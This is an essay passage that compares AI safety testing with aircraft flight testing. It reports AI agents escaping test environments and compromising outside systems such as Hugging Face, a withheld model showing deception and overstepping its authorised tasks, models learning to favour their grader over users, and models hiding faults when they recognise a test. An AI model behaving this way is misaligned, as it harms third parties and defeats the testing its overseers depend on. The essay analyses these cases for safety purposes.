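Researchers have begun to look for the difference directly. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and some other authority, such as its users, liked another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.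 That was a small project for a training course, and the two models differ in many ways, so the conflicting results mainly show that nobody yet knows how general the problem is.

The closest parallel to this difficulty in aircraft testing is that test pilots sometimes hid a fault by adapting to it. But the pilots wanted the engineers to find the fault, and harder tasks usually exposed it. If a model has a reason to pass, making the test harder may only help the model recognise that it is being tested.

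### Keeping a failure inside the test

Test pilots fly over dry lake beds or empty ranges, away from bystanders, and a crash is obvious. Recent AI tests have been less well isolated, and their failures have been harder to notice.

The UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice in cyber tests at the time. It has since changed the practice. In Anthropic's four cases, a configuration error connected the models to the open internet during exercises built by the same outside partner.

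Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the cases on 30 July. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. One of them recorded a fourth case, from January 2026, so for about seven months the company did not know that a model had broken into somebody's system during a test.

A more serious escape happened at OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that the company's agents had left their intended environment the month before and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then paused part of its work on its most advanced models.

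These failures did limited damage, and iterate-and-test writers can reasonably compare them with the YF-16's unplanned flight, which also ended well and led to a correction. But Oestricher had fuel for a short flight and one place to land, so the YF-16 stayed within its engineers' reach. A model that gets out of its environment has less definite limits. Axios describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power beyond human control. No agent is known to have done this. If one did, its developer would have no equivalent of an ejection seat, which lets people escape the aircraft.

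Aviation is less able to confine faults once a design enters service, because thousands of aircraft can run the same software, as the A320 alert showed. AI models enter service much faster, and every copy has the same faults from the first day.

### Who can stop

The best evidence that testing can restrain an AI company comes from OpenAI. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

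This compares well with the Gripen's continued displays. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and says that this had "a real competitive cost". (This may be the pause that Axios described.)

However, the decision covered only the release. Unlike a grounded aircraft, a withheld model can stay in use inside the company. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers internal use more likely than customer use to lead to catastrophic harm from misalignment. If that is right, withholding a model from customers leaves most of this risk in place.

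OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The Gripen took far longer to return to flight after its first crash, but software can be changed faster than an aircraft, so the short interval does not show that OpenAI hurried. After more training, a model may pass the same tests either because the fault is gone or because the model has learned to hide it. The METR reviewers' doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that it can be hard to tell which.

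Nobody outside Anthropic could have forced the decision. In aviation, an air force could ground a fleet, and Sweden's accident board could investigate how Saab handled its own fault reports. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's October review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but METR's two November reports appeared with redactions.

Voluntary commitments have also weakened. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a charge by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the latest version of the company's safety policy abandons its unilateral promises to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including delaying a model.

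Flexibility has some value, since a rigid rule can stop harmless work. But the Gripen's managers also had complete flexibility, and they had a display schedule to meet. OpenAI says competition drives progress and gives people choice, but it also asks for shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. By asking for them, OpenAI concedes that any company that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

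### What copying and rerunning can make up for

Unlike any flight test team, AI developers can run the same model again from the same starting point. Swedish investigators had to reconstruct the last seconds over Stockholm from recordings, but the UK institute could replay its incident, change a single statement about the target, and count how often the model attacked. Someone with an open model could repeat Apollo Research and OpenAI's experiment at home.

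AI developers can also examine far more of what happened than air forces, which have never reviewed every minute of every flight. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known cases again and no others as bad. This is only weak evidence that the search misses few cases, because a method that caught half of all such cases would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

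A company can also run 300,000 automated tests on an AI system, more than any flight test programme could. For faults that occur at random and show up in tests, the case for iterating and testing is therefore stronger with AI than it ever was with aircraft.

Repeating tests reduces random error, but it does not reveal a fault that the tests never trigger, like the one that appeared on the AFTI/F-16's flight 44. An AI model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pass the 300,000th run for the same reason it passed the first.

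Copying a model also multiplies how often it is used. Suppose tests show that a model does something harmful in fewer than one task in 100,000. If its copies perform 10 million tasks a day, they could still commit almost 100 harmful acts a day. Developers can accept that if each act does little harm and they can undo it, and they can use the failures to improve the next version.

If a single act would be irreversible, the requirement is much stricter. Keeping the chance of even one such act below 5 percent over those 10 million tasks requires a rate under one in 200 million. Showing that by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 600 million clean runs. That is conceivable for a large company, since Anthropic has already searched 481 million transcripts. But those runs would support the 5 percent limit for only one day of tasks, and keeping the same limit over a hundred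 days would require 60 billion. Developers of flight software faced the same problem and could not rely on testing alone.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* separates reversible threats from irreversible ones and argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from either, at least for the kinds of misalignment it considers most likely. The same distinction makes sense for a test programme. Developers can learn about reversible faults by running into them, as Saab eventually did with rate limiting, but for irreversible faults they need a reason to expect safety that doesn't depend on having seen the failure. More tests provide that reason only if the model behaves the same way in use as it does in the test, and the UK institute's results don't settle whether it does.
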